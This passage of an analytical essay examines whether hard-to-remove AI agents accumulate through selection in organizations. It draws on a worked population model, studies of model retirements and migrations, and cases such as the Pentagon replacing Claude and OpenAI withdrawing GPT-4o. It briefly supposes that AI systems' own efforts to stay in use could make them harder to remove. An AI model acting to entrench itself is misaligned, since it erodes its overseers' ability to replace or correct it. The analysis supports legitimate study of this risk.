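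A calculation therefore cannot settle whether the rise is really selection. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, makes the general point that such a split only describes a change, and that reading it as cause and effect requires further assumptions. It is more useful for a company to ask whether the share would still have risen if easy-to-remove and hard-to-remove agents had been equally likely to be dropped.

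The equation also works at two levels, within companies and between them, which helps account for harm to the host companies. Suppose two companies have equal numbers of agents, and 20 percent are hard to remove in company A and 60 percent in company B. One review with copying raises these shares to 27.3 and 69.2 percent. Suppose company A also grows by 10 percent while company B does not grow. The difference in growth lowers the combined share by 1.0 point, but the changes inside the companies raise it by 8.2 points, so the share rises from 40 to 47.3 percent.

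Critics have called the equation a tautology, and compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win, a team has to score one more goal than its opponent. Gardner answers that this is just what a child learning the game needs to know. The equation defines selection but does not predict it, and Frank adds that it has too little information on its own to follow a population over many rounds. Projecting the share to the eleventh review requires assumptions about e, h and copying at every review.

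The equation would hold equally well if hard-to-remove systems were dying out, which limits its support for Hendrycks's claim that it formally justifies each of Lewontin's three conditions. Only observed rates can show whether the share of such systems is rising or falling.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that all agents work equally well. In practice, an agent may be hard to remove because it has connections that make it work better, and then a low h partly reflects quality. Another hard-to-remove agent may be worse than its rivals, and the company may drop it despite the cost. If rivals improved so quickly that h rose to 0.3, the share with bought replacements would settle at 12.9 percent instead of 30.8.

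Boudry and Friederich's argument suggests that managers could select agents for being controllable, which might even reverse the removal rates. With e = 0.1 and h = 0.4, hard agents would settle at 2.7 percent if the company bought replacements. If it copied survivors instead, the ratio of hard to easy agents would shrink by a third at each review. Managers could also lower q by refusing to buy hard-to-remove agents.

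The model also assumes that an agent's type is fixed when it arrives, whereas the insurer's agent became entangled over two years of use. Suppose instead that every agent on sale is easy to remove, but one in ten easy agents that survive a review becomes hard to remove before the next. With no retirement, the hard-to-remove share settles at 37.5 percent, although the company never bought or copied a hard agent. If a provider retires 80 percent of agents each period and the replacements start out easy to remove, the share settles at 1.4 percent. If the replacements instead inherit their predecessor's type nine times in ten, it settles at 24.3 percent. Retirement matters more here because entanglement takes time to build up and retirement interrupts it.

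Real agents also vary in how hard they are to remove, and the rate at which companies drop them may change with budgets or an agent's age. A company may drop many agents at once when it leaves a vendor. These differences would alter the percentages, but whether hard-to-remove agents gain or lose share would still depend largely on the same quantities.

### Three points of dispute

One dispute is over what a successor or copy inherits. When replacements are bought and retirement is frequent, the hard-to-remove share can be 10.7 or 30.8 percent, depending on the answer. When systems are copied, the answer can determine whether hard-to-remove systems spread at all. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that only 8 percent of migrations away from retired models switched provider. Staying with a provider continues a lineage, but the new model may or may not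 be as hard to remove as the old one.

In the worked model, removal depends on the gap between e and h. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats language models as a Darwinian population, but assumes that a model's chance of being kept or copied rises with its success in deployment. On that assumption, being hard to remove would help a system only if hard-to-remove systems also tended to perform better. If organizations instead drop whatever is easiest to drop, hard-to-remove systems can spread without performing any better.

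The remaining dispute is whether the trait arises without intent. The model does not settle this, because it assumes that some agents on sale are hard to remove or become so in use. *The evolution of Gaia(s)* similarly argues that differences in survival can filter out biospheres that do not last, but do not explain any tendency to acquire traits that help them last. For AI systems, such traits could come from staff requests, a vendor's design or a system's own efforts to stay in use.

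An experiment that looks for such traits needs a comparison group without selection, because biased variation can also make a trait more common. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* includes a neutral condition as this comparison. When the simulated market rewarded accuracy, agents used more tokens over time, but token use also tended to rise in the neutral condition, so the researchers could not attribute the increase to selection.

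## What carries over when an AI model is retired

In the worked model, frequent retirement keeps the hard-to-remove share near 11 percent if every replacement comes fresh from the market, but the share still reaches 31 percent if each successor inherits its predecessor's type. The provider decides when to retire a model, and the more of the old system the customer then keeps, the closer the share is likely to be to 31 percent.

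### Retirement schedules

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires models to free capacity for new ones. It gives at least 60 days' notice, and after the retirement date every request to the old model fails. The eight Claude models that Anthropic retired in 2026 lasted between 12 and 25 months, going by the dates in their identifiers. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models but can withdraw a preview model with two weeks' notice. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, sets a retirement date 18 months after launch and grants no extensions.

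These schedules mostly don't depend on how much a customer would lose, which fits the worked model's assumption that easy and hard agents have the same chance of retirement. However, OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who want to keep a model past its shutdown date. Microsoft retired one version of GPT-4o in March 2026 but plans to keep customers' fine-tuned copies, which they had trained further on their own examples, running until October 2027. Both exceptions help the customers who would find a change hardest, so hard-to-remove systems probably have a slightly lower chance of retirement than the worked model assumes.

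The provider also recommends a successor. Every replacement Anthropic recommends is another Claude model, and OpenAI recommends its own models. OpenAI tells customers they can ask Codex, its coding agent, to move their software to the recommended model.

When Microsoft retires a model, it automatically moves its standard customers to a newer one. When it retired two versions of GPT-4o, it switched these customers to GPT-5.1, which it had not previously offered on its regional standard plan. Afterward it offered GPT-5.1 in all eight regions where they had been using the old versions, because it was replacing those versions there. Customers can turn off automatic upgrades, but then their software stops working on the retirement date. Those who pay for reserved capacity have to switch models themselves.

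A company can also remove a model from one product and keep it in another. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available to other companies' software. OpenAI plans to end that access in January 2027. Under that schedule, an office whose claims software calls the model directly would keep it eleven months longer than an office whose staff used it through ChatGPT.

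### Who replaced a retired model, and with what

*When the Model Retires*, Hyungjin Lukas Kim's September 2026 study, follows what happened in open-source applications after the AI models they used were retired. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for commits (saved changes to a program) that named a retired model alongside words such as "migrate" or "shutdown", and found 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of the commits to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 3,933 of those concerned models that had already shut down.

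Two researchers then independently judged a sample of 300 matched commits. Only 62 percent were moves away from a retired model. Many of the others updated documentation or a list of models. Kim used the sample to correct the main estimates.

About 82 percent of the genuine migrations came after the shutdown date. Of the late migrations sampled, 40 percent repaired something that had stopped working and 45 percent looked like planned changes. Some failures went unnoticed for weeks because the software hid them, and one program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

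Kim excluded commits made more than 30 days before a retirement announcement, so the 82 percent figure leaves out people who moved early and describes only applications still using a model when notice came. Late migrations were much less common when notice was longer. After OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, an interface for building agents, 13 percent of migrations were late. For Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, 89 percent were late.

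Few of these projects switched providers when their model was retired. Of the 2,236 commits that named a new model, 8 percent switched to another company's model, roughly 70 percent chose a model from the company that had retired the old one, and 16 percent added a second provider while keeping the first. Projects that reported a breakage were no more likely to switch providers than projects that didn't.

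Kim could see only projects that migrated and said so, which leaves out abandoned projects and those that changed models without naming the old one. The 8 percent figure therefore describes how migrating projects chose a successor, not how many projects gave up on AI when their model disappeared. Open-source applications also differ from systems such as an insurer's claims system, which has contracts, auditors and waiting customers.

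### How much code a replacement takes

The amount of new code varied widely by kind of application. Some applications only send a prompt to a model, while others give the model tools, have it look up documents before answering, or use a fine-tuned copy.

| Type of application | Migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent with tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
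| Document lookup | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Kim inferred an application's type from the code that the commit changed, so a larger change was more likely to reveal a tool or a document store. The 693-line figure also comes from only 62 cases. In the smaller set of migrations that people had checked, prompt-only applications needed about 7 lines and the other types needed between 224 and 411. Applications built around a model still take far more work to move than those that only send it text.

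Fine-tuning makes a model harder to replace, but the results of fine-tuning can be lost when the model is retired. Under OpenAI's policy, fine-tuned copies shut down with the model they came from. The customer keeps its training examples but needs a new model to train on them, and OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service to new training in January 2027. A fine-tuned copy may therefore be the hardest kind of model to replace and still have no later model derived from it.

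Other features pass to the successor almost every time. In 94 percent of migrations, programmers had to edit the application's source code because the model's name was written there instead of in a settings file. A migration is a good time to add a layer of software that makes the next replacement easier, but programmers added one in fewer than 5 percent of the roughly 3,800 migrations in applications that lacked it. The rest passed the old arrangement on. If traits in general carried over that reliably, the hard-to-remove share in the worked model would settle at 26 percent, even with a provider retiring 80 percent of models each period. However, a model's name in the source code does little by itself to make the model harder to remove, and nobody has measured how often the connections that make removal more difficult carry over.

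### Two companies that had to change models

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a model replacement at Verint, which makes customer-service software. Verint's question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly from call-center staff who need an answer while a customer waits. The system ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic was about to retire. Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models and faces a model retirement roughly every 12 months.

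The team tried the existing prompt on other models, and six of them answered more accurately than Claude 3 Haiku on both test sets. The team then rewrote the prompt for one of the new models by hand, with an Amazon tool, and with software that searches for better prompts. None of the rewrites was clearly better than the original.

Verint left Anthropic. It chose Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, for most of the work, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite where the system processes files. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored best on accuracy, but it cost more and was unavailable in several regions where Verint has customers. A system that had run for over two years and served dozens of large companies could change both model and provider with almost the same prompt. This is good evidence against strong attachment to one model, though the tests used only a few hundred questions, all in English.

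In this case, the rest of the system stayed in place and limited the choice of a new model. The software around the model requires answers in XML, a structured text format, with a flag for questions the model can't answer. Two of OpenAI's open models failed because they didn't produce the format reliably. Qwen3-32B had the same trouble until the team added examples to the prompt. Verint had already ruled out many models over bias, licensing, cost or where they would store data. Any candidate also had to do at least as well as the old model.

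The search company Tursio had slightly more trouble switching models. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tursio's application passed all its tests on GPT-4-32k, the model it was built on. When OpenAI scheduled that model for shutdown, Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI soon scheduled for shutdown too. With the old prompts, the application passed 97.3 percent of its tests on GPT-4.5-preview and 98 percent on GPT-4.1. The newer models sometimes misread column names, for example mistaking a count of late payments for a date.

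Tursio rewrote its prompts, which brought the score on GPT-4.1 back to 100 percent. The new prompts state rules that GPT-4-32k had inferred, so the application now relies less on the quirks of one model. Tursio also built a set of 110 questions from its customers' work to test future replacements. Each forced change probably made the next one easier, at least for replacing the model. Tursio stayed with OpenAI throughout.

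### Habits and memories that outlast a model

A new model can inherit its predecessor's behavior as well as its software. An agent that works for months keeps a record of earlier sessions, and the next model reads it. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, gave agents a series of linked shopping, travel and web-search tasks and changed the model partway through but kept the same harness. The new model tended to adopt the search style and working habits in the old model's record.

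Continuing from another model's record helped when a stronger model had written it. In one shopping task, the small Qwen3.5-4B on its own typed short product searches and bought the wrong item. When it continued from a larger model's record, it used more detailed searches and bought the right one. Weak habits also spread. After reading the small model's record, the larger model checked its work less often and completed fewer tasks than it did with its own record. The pattern held even when the researchers compared only runs in which both models had succeeded and failed at the same earlier tasks.

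Summarizing the record weakened the effect. When the larger model took over from the small one, it completed 23.7 percent of the remaining tasks with the full record and 29.9 percent with a summary. When the small model took over from the larger one, summarizing cut its success from 28.6 to 14.7 percent, because the summary left out useful habits, information, or both. An insurer that passes the entangled agent's full conversations to a new model might also pass on the agent's readiness to accept custom requests. This is a guess, because Choi and colleagues measured other habits, such as search length and frequency of checking.

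A model's stored notes can also carry over to its replacement. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had one small open model write down the facts in 48 invented histories and another answer questions from the result. When the first model filled in records with a fixed structure, changing the writer made almost no difference to accuracy. When it wrote notes in its own words, changing the writer raised accuracy by 9.9 percentage points in one direction and lowered it by 13.3 points in the other, because one of the two models left more out of its notes. The average loss over both directions did not exceed the five-point threshold that Goyal and Ray had set in advance.

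The missing facts could not be recovered from the notes. None of 48 attempts to repair inherited notes without the original history restored 90 percent of the accuracy the new model reached with its own notes. With the original history, 34 of 48 attempts in one direction succeeded. So a company that deletes old records after its agent has summarized them leaves every later model dependent on that summary. The experiment used small models and artificial histories, but the cause of the failures, that nobody kept the missing facts, doesn't depend on either.

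### Users who stay with an old model

Some users stay with a model long after better ones appear. *State of AI* grouped OpenRouter's users by the month in which they first used a model and counted how many came back later. Most groups shrank fast, but about 40 percent of those who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month. Users who started later were much less likely to stay. No group stayed with Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick in large numbers.

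According to the paper, the first users had a problem no earlier model could solve, and then built their software around the one that solved it. This could be attachment in the sense that matters here, but it could also be satisfaction. Switching models on OpenRouter often means changing one name in a request, so people who stay probably like the model they use. The authors work for OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, which both have an interest in finding loyal customers. In any case, Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 in June 2026, so its most devoted users had about 13 months with it.

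A provider can't retire an open model so easily, since other companies can keep running it. Li and colleagues saw this with both Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models when they examined requests to AI Ping, a service their company runs that routes customers to different providers. Qwen2.5-72B still received many requests in late 2025, after Alibaba had released newer versions, and QwQ-32B remained in use after Qwen3-32B appeared.

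Large companies also keep using models that do the job. Wang and colleagues found that 75 percent of the Anthropic customers they surveyed were using one of the company's two newest main models, while many OpenAI customers still relied on older ones that "work well enough". They concluded that switching costs were rising and that early suppliers benefited. Their firm owns a stake in OpenAI, so it has a reason to welcome that conclusion. OpenAI has since scheduled GPT-5, one of those older models, for shutdown on December 11, 2026.

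Other customers upgrade quickly. In Menlo Ventures' 2025 survey, only 11 percent of respondents had changed provider in a year, but use of Claude Sonnet 3.5 among Anthropic's customers fell from 83 to 16 percent within a month of Claude 4's release. Menlo invests in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, so it has an interest in finding that customers upgrade quickly and rarely leave.

That rapid fall reflects most customers moving within weeks of a better model appearing, two months before Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's retirement. Kim's figures describe the customers still using the old model when the announcement came, who tended to wait until it failed. Of the migrations that Kim matched to the retirement, 91 percent came after the shutdown.

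### Four things that could persist

When the insurer's provider retires the model inside the entangled agent, four things might continue: the model, the setup around it, the provider's line of models, or the insurer's reliance on AI to settle claims. The evidence is strong for some of these, but there is almost none for others.

| What might persist | What usually ends it | What the evidence suggests |
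|---|---|---|
| The model | A better model or a retirement date | 12 to 25 months for Claude models retired in 2026; longer for some open models |
| The setup | A redesign, a different application, or the closure of a tool it runs on | About 95 percent of migrations without a layer for changing models didn't add one; nobody has measured how long setups last |
| The provider's lineage | A change of provider | 8 percent of migrations in Kim's study; 11 percent of Menlo's respondents in a year |
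| Reliance on AI for the task | A return to staff or ordinary software | None of these studies counted such returns |

The model is the weakest candidate, since it goes on a date that the customer doesn't choose.

Customers tend to stay with a provider's line of models longer than with any one model. If 8 percent of customers left at each retirement, about two-thirds would remain after five retirements, and it would take more than eight to lose half. At Menlo's rate of 11 percent a year, half would be gone in about six years. At these rates, a customer whose models each last a year would use ten models in a decade and change provider about once. These estimates assume that the rate stays constant and no one returns, and Verint shows that a careful customer can leave at once.

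Setups probably last longest when they consist of a company's own files and connections. A provider can retire the parts that run on its service, just as it can retire a model. OpenAI closed the Assistants API in August 2026 and scheduled its Agent Builder and a feature for storing prompts to close on November 30. It told customers to move the stored prompts into their own software. A company that does this has a setup that the provider can't retire.

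Reliance on AI is the hardest to observe because it can remain after everything else is gone. Suppose the insurer replaces the entangled agent with a portable one from another provider, so that the old model, setup and lineage are all gone. If no one on the staff has settled a claim by hand for four years, the insurer still can't do without an AI system. Verint's team considered about a dozen replacement models, and nothing in its account suggests that it considered working without one.

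It can therefore be true both that competition removes any one system and that hard-to-remove systems accumulate. The first claim fits the evidence on models, which are retired so often that they have almost no time to benefit from being hard to replace. Both companies also found a successor that did as well or better with modest changes. The second claim could hold for setups, because retiring a model does not remove its setup. In the worked model, a company may replace the AI model inside a hard-to-remove agent ten times without the review ever succeeding in removing the agent. A count of models would then show rapid replacement, even though none of the agent's connections to the accounting department had been replaced.

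This doesn't establish the second argument, because the migration figures can't separate how good a setup is from how hard it is to remove. Long-lasting reliance on AI is evidence of selection only if it persists in some tasks and not others for reasons other than quality. If companies tried AI in many tasks and later dropped it mainly where they still had enough trained staff to work without it, selection would be acting on the uses of AI, regardless of the model or setup. No one seems to have looked for this pattern.

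### What a copy can inherit

A setup is easier to pass to a new model in the same office than to another office. When an insurer replaces an agent whose output goes to its accounting department, the successor keeps that link, but a copy of the agent deployed elsewhere starts without it. Selection by copying can therefore spread hard-to-remove systems only if something in the template makes the copies hard to remove where they are deployed.

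Agent builders increasingly put such templates into skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) describes one for customer support. It contains a written manual, fixed programs for tasks such as opening a case and saving an answer, a settings file, and a collection of support articles. The program that saves answers rejects any that don't match a set format. The package stays the same when the agent is upgraded to a new model.

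That check is a template trait, since every copy has it. It could make copies easier to remove, because each one keeps its output in the same documented form. A template could instead include an instruction to produce whatever layout a department asks for. Each copy would then start with no custom layouts and collect its own, as the entangled agent did over two years, so the layouts would differ from site to site even though the instruction was the same.

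Identical templates can also have different effects. Chen and Xia (2026), in *SkVM*, analyzed 118,000 skills and observed that the same skill can behave differently under different models and harnesses. They built a system that adapts each skill to the model running it. Without such adaptation, a copied instruction to accept custom requests might have a strong effect in one office and little in another, which would weaken inheritance even though the text is the same.

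The worked model can show how much more slowly copying spreads hard-to-remove agents when copies inherit only a tendency to become hard to remove. Suppose a company has two templates, and every new copy of either starts out easy to remove. Under the accommodating template, which accepts any custom request, 30 percent of the easy agents that survive a review become hard to remove before the next one. Under the strict template, which allows only standard formats, none do. As before, each review drops 40 percent of easy agents and 10 percent of hard ones, and the company fills vacancies by copying randomly chosen survivors.

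If the accommodating template starts with 10 percent of the agents, it gains nothing at the first review because all its agents are still easy to remove. It then spreads slowly and passes half of the agents at the fourteenth review. Hard-to-remove agents passed half in six reviews when they passed on their type perfectly. If the company continues the reviews, the accommodating template eventually takes over, and 64 percent of the agents are hard to remove at any one time.

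If both templates are equally accommodating, copying no longer favors either one. Agents become entangled in use, and the hard-to-remove share again settles at 64 percent. The share would be the same if the company bought equally accommodating agents from a vendor, so finding entangled agents in many offices would not show that copying spread the trait.

The same tendency could spread to many offices without anyone copying a system. In Kim's data, 43 percent of the matched commits carried a note that an AI coding assistant had helped write them. If a popular assistant tends to write model names into source code, or to invent a new file format for each request, it could do so in thousands of unrelated projects. Kim drew no conclusion from the figure, which doesn't show what habits the assistants have.

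A company could test for an inherited tendency to become entangled by installing copies of an entangled agent in some new offices and copies of a portable agent in others, with the same kind of work and staff. After a year, it would count the connections each copy had acquired and estimate the cost of removing it. If the two groups had similar results, the original office would have caused the entanglement, and copying the agent would not spread it.

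## Whether organizations remove the worst system or the easiest one

An office can copy an entangled agent only if the agent is still running. In the worked model it usually is, because the company drops 40 percent of its easy-to-remove agents at each review but only 10 percent of its hard-to-remove ones. If real managers instead drop whichever systems work worst, however much trouble that causes, the gap between the two rates closes and hard-to-remove systems stop gaining share. No one seems to have published removal rates for AI agents by how hard they are to remove. But researchers have surveyed managers about ordinary business software, auditors have followed old government systems for years, and two organizations have recently withdrawn popular AI models publicly.

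### Why managers plan to replace software

For *An Exploration of Organizational Level Information Systems Discontinuance Intentions* (2011), Furneaux and Wade interviewed managers who decide when to retire software, then surveyed a random sample of senior information-systems managers at US and Canadian organizations. Managers were more inclined to replace a system when it fell short of the organization's needs, when support was hard to get, and when it had few technical ties to other systems.

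This is close to the evidence required for the selection argument. The analysis estimated these influences together, so the effect of integration is not just a by-product of integrated systems being more capable. Poor performance mattered too, so managers seem to weigh both how bad a system is and how tightly it is connected, with many connections giving a bad system some protection from removal.

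Formby's 2014 thesis, *Determinants of packaged software discontinuance intentions*, reached a similar result in South Africa. Formby surveyed decision-makers at 103 organizations about software they had bought ready-made. The strongest predictors of intending to drop it were poor performance, poor fit with the organization's needs, and low integration with its business and other technology. Formby extended Furneaux and Wade's framework, so any weakness in how that framework measures integration may affect both surveys.

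In the 2011 survey, money already invested in a system did not clearly weaken the intention to replace it, although the managers interviewed beforehand had suggested that it would. This does little to undermine the selection argument, because past spending is not a removal cost. The insurer cannot recover what it paid to set up the entangled agent, but it can still avoid spending $300,000 on new connections by keeping the agent. *Impediments to Information Systems Replacement* (Furneaux and Wade, 2017), a later survey of 112 senior managers, found that investment had an indirect effect. Greater investment and complexity made replacing a system look riskier, and managers who saw more risk were less inclined to replace it.

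In *System Life Expectancy and the Maintenance Effort*, Swanson and Dans (2000) studied 758 systems in 54 organizations and found that managers expected larger systems to stay in use longer, although earlier advice to managers had suggested the opposite. A large system usually costs more to replace, but it may also do more valuable work, so size alone doesn't show why managers expect to keep it.

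Swanson and Dans also concluded that managers balance the upkeep they give a system against how long they expect to keep it. If managers spend more on the systems they expect to keep, being hard to remove can make a system better. An insurer that knows it is stuck with the entangled agent has good reason to fix the agent's errors. Someone who compared agents a few years later would find the entangled one better than its rivals and might conclude that it had lasted because of its quality.

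All of these surveys record intentions or expectations, and a manager who intends to replace a system can still put it off. Managers probably do this most often with the systems that are hardest to remove. If so, the surveys understate how much the difficulty of removal protects a system.

### Taking a system out in stages

In *Intensifying to cease*, Mehrizi, Modol and Nezhad (2019) followed four makers of office software as they replaced their products and the operating system underneath. One chief executive envied new competitors because they could start with the right technology, while the executive's own company had to fight "the monster we have created over the years".

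The four companies differed in how much they had promised to clients and how far their products depended on one another. The smallest had 40 employees, about ten clients and a single product. Two large companies had 900 and 450 employees, roughly 1,000 and 900 clients, and dozens of interdependent products. The larger one had the bargaining power to make clients give up the old software and to hand its support to outside firms. The other habitually granted clients' requests, and Mehrizi and colleagues classed its commitments as unavoidable. The insurer was in much the same position, because its claims agent also became entangled through a series of reasonable requests.

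Several forces keep an old system in use. For example, people who know it well get more out of it, and an office where everyone uses it needs less effort to coordinate. Mehrizi and colleagues found that companies removing an old system often had to strengthen some of these forces for a while, so that it would not fail before its replacement could take over. Rising spending on an old system could therefore mean either that it has become entrenched or that the company is preparing to remove it.

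### Government systems marked for replacement

Government audits better show how long a removal takes once officials agree that a system should go. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 65 aging systems and named the ten most in need of modernization. Some ran on outdated code or equipment its makers no longer supported, and some had major security risks. According to GAO's *A Look at the Federal Government's Aging Computer Systems* (2019), seven of the ten agencies had written plans to modernize, but most of the plans lacked key elements, and the other three agencies had no written plan.

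Six years later, agencies had finished three of the ten projects. The trade publication FedScoop reported that the other seven systems were between 23 and 59 years old and cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year to run. As of February 2025, four of the remaining projects were due in the next few years, two were due in five years or more, and one had no plan, according to *GAO Reconfirms Federal IT Must Be Modernized*, by the advocacy group Citizens Against Government Waste.

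Three of the ten systems were removed in just under six years, or about 6 percent a year, which is lower than the 10 percent assumed for hard agents in the worked model. At the observed rate, half of such a group would still be running after about 11 years. Auditors had publicly named these systems among the worst in government, so being bad was not enough to get them removed quickly.

Part of the reason is money. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and GAO estimates that about 80 percent goes to running existing systems, which leaves around $20 billion for everything else. Planning is also weak. In GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), auditors named 11 critical systems, some of them from the earlier list, and found complete modernization plans for only three. In Britain, the National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that government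 departments were using at least 228 outdated systems, and that about half had no fully funded plan to fix the problem.

The same 2019 review also contains evidence on the other side, since agencies listed at least 94 old systems that they had successfully modernized in the previous five years. The two lists can't establish whether agencies dealt with the easy systems and left the hard ones. GAO chose its ten systems partly because they were critical, agencies chose which successes to report, and neither list records how hard each system was to replace compared with how badly it worked.

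Modernizing a system can also preserve much of what made it awkward. Some agencies translated old code into a newer language, and others moved an old service to rented computers. Alexandrova, Rapanotti and Horrocks studied such projects in government and observed that staff tend to treat the old software's features as requirements for its replacement. The new system then reproduces procedures that existed only because of the old one's technical limits. An insurer would be doing the same if it required the entangled agent's successor to support all of the agent's custom formats.

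Agencies can keep running old software on their own equipment after a vendor stops supporting it, and GAO has found several that did. They can't keep using a provider-hosted model after its retirement date, so the comparison with AI holds mainly for setups and open models.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model to operate on the military's classified networks. It also worked inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the military uses to sort and analyze intelligence.

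Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed every lawful use, and Anthropic refused on February 26, 2026. PBS reported that President Trump then told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products at once but gave the Pentagon six months, because the technology was already part of military platforms. So even an order that overrode the difficulty of removal made some allowance for it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3. On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 2.

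Officials and users expected trouble for different reasons. Before the order, an official pointed to the quality of the alternatives, telling reporters that replacing Claude quickly would be hard because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialized government work (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)). Users emphasized how much they had built around the model. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) reported their estimate on March 20, and Scientific American noted that the change would be hardest on people who had built the most customized workflows and learned where Claude tended to go wrong.

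Fine Day Radio, a local station, reported that developers resented losing agents they had built to process large volumes of data, that some personnel were "slow-rolling" the replacement, and that one agency's chief information officer planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. Waiting can make financial sense. If the insurer were ordered to remove its entangled agent and thought the order had an even chance of lapsing before the deadline, starting at once would risk wasting $300,000.

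Other parts of the military moved quickly. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven* (Rozouvan and Barton) quotes a Marine colonel who said on March 20, the same day as the 18-month warning, that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven. In September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products by early October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article based on a BBC report. The removal took about seven months, one more than the order allowed and 11 fewer than users had predicted. The article attributes the missed deadline to Claude's presence in several systems.

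Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television on October 11 that the change had had no operational impact. The replacements Sankar named were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He also credited customers' ability to switch models for Palantir's commercial growth, so the company gains if switching looks painless. Michael, who was defending the decision, said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. No published test compares the military's results before and after the change.

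The Pentagon kept Maven and removed Claude from it, which was fairly easy because Maven was built to let users choose among models. As a result, the part of the work that outsiders might have expected to be most entangled with Claude was among the earliest to move. The military still seems to rely on AI. Sankar claims that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If that is roughly right, the military could give up Claude far more easily than it could give up AI.

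The case also gives some support to the view that buyers select for control. The Pentagon dropped Claude because the supplier's terms restricted what the military could do with it, not because it worked badly or cost too much. The Pentagon accepted months of disruption to get models without those limits. Michael also drew a lesson about the difficulty of removing a system, saying it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it.

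A federal appeals court upheld Claude's exclusion by two votes to one on September 25, but Claude could still return. Morse (2026) argued in late November that the full court would probably rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

### GPT-4o's withdrawal and return

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they had built writing projects around GPT-4o and others because they liked its warmer manner. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any later withdrawal.

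GPT-4o lasted another six months. OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. The second removal went ahead despite further protests.

The 0.1 percent figure understates users' attachment to GPT-4o. Only paying customers could choose the model, and they had to select it from a menu in place of the default. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice. Because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, 0.1 percent would also be several hundred thousand people. Still, most customers who could have kept GPT-4o had stopped using it by choice within six months.

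The users' losses mattered to OpenAI only as far as they threatened its income or reputation. That threat was large enough to reverse a decision in August 2025, but no longer was by February. An office has a similar problem when the people who depend on an agent don't decide whether to keep it. The claims team may know exactly what it would lose, but that can't influence the review if the finance director doesn't hear about it.

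The protests may have affected GPT-4o's successors more than GPT-4o itself. OpenAI said that user feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave people more control over how warm the model sounds. The warmth that made customers reluctant to give up GPT-4o thus carried over, at least in part, to later models. But people also enjoyed that warmth, so its survival is weak evidence that being hard to give up helped it spread.

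### Separating quality from removal cost

An agent that has run for ten years may be good, too entangled to remove easily, or both, and its age doesn't show which. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Several explanations predict the same observations, so more observations of the same kind won't settle which is right.

Comparing the removal rates of entangled and portable agents can mislead even with perfect records. Suppose a company ignores removal cost and drops 10 percent of its good agents and 40 percent of its poor ones each year. Staff build more connections to agents that work well, so 80 percent of the entangled agents are good, compared with 20 percent of the portable ones. The company then drops 16 percent of its entangled agents and 34 percent of its portable ones each year. Someone comparing only these two rates would conclude that entanglement roughly halves the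 risk of removal, although it has no effect in this example.

Researchers can test these explanations by comparing agents of equal measured quality that differ in how tightly the organization has connected them to its other systems. The hypothetical yearly removal rates below show what each explanation predicts.

| What drives removal | Good, portable | Good, entangled | Poor, portable | Poor, entangled |
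|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Removal cost only | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Both | 10% | 5% | 40% | 15% |

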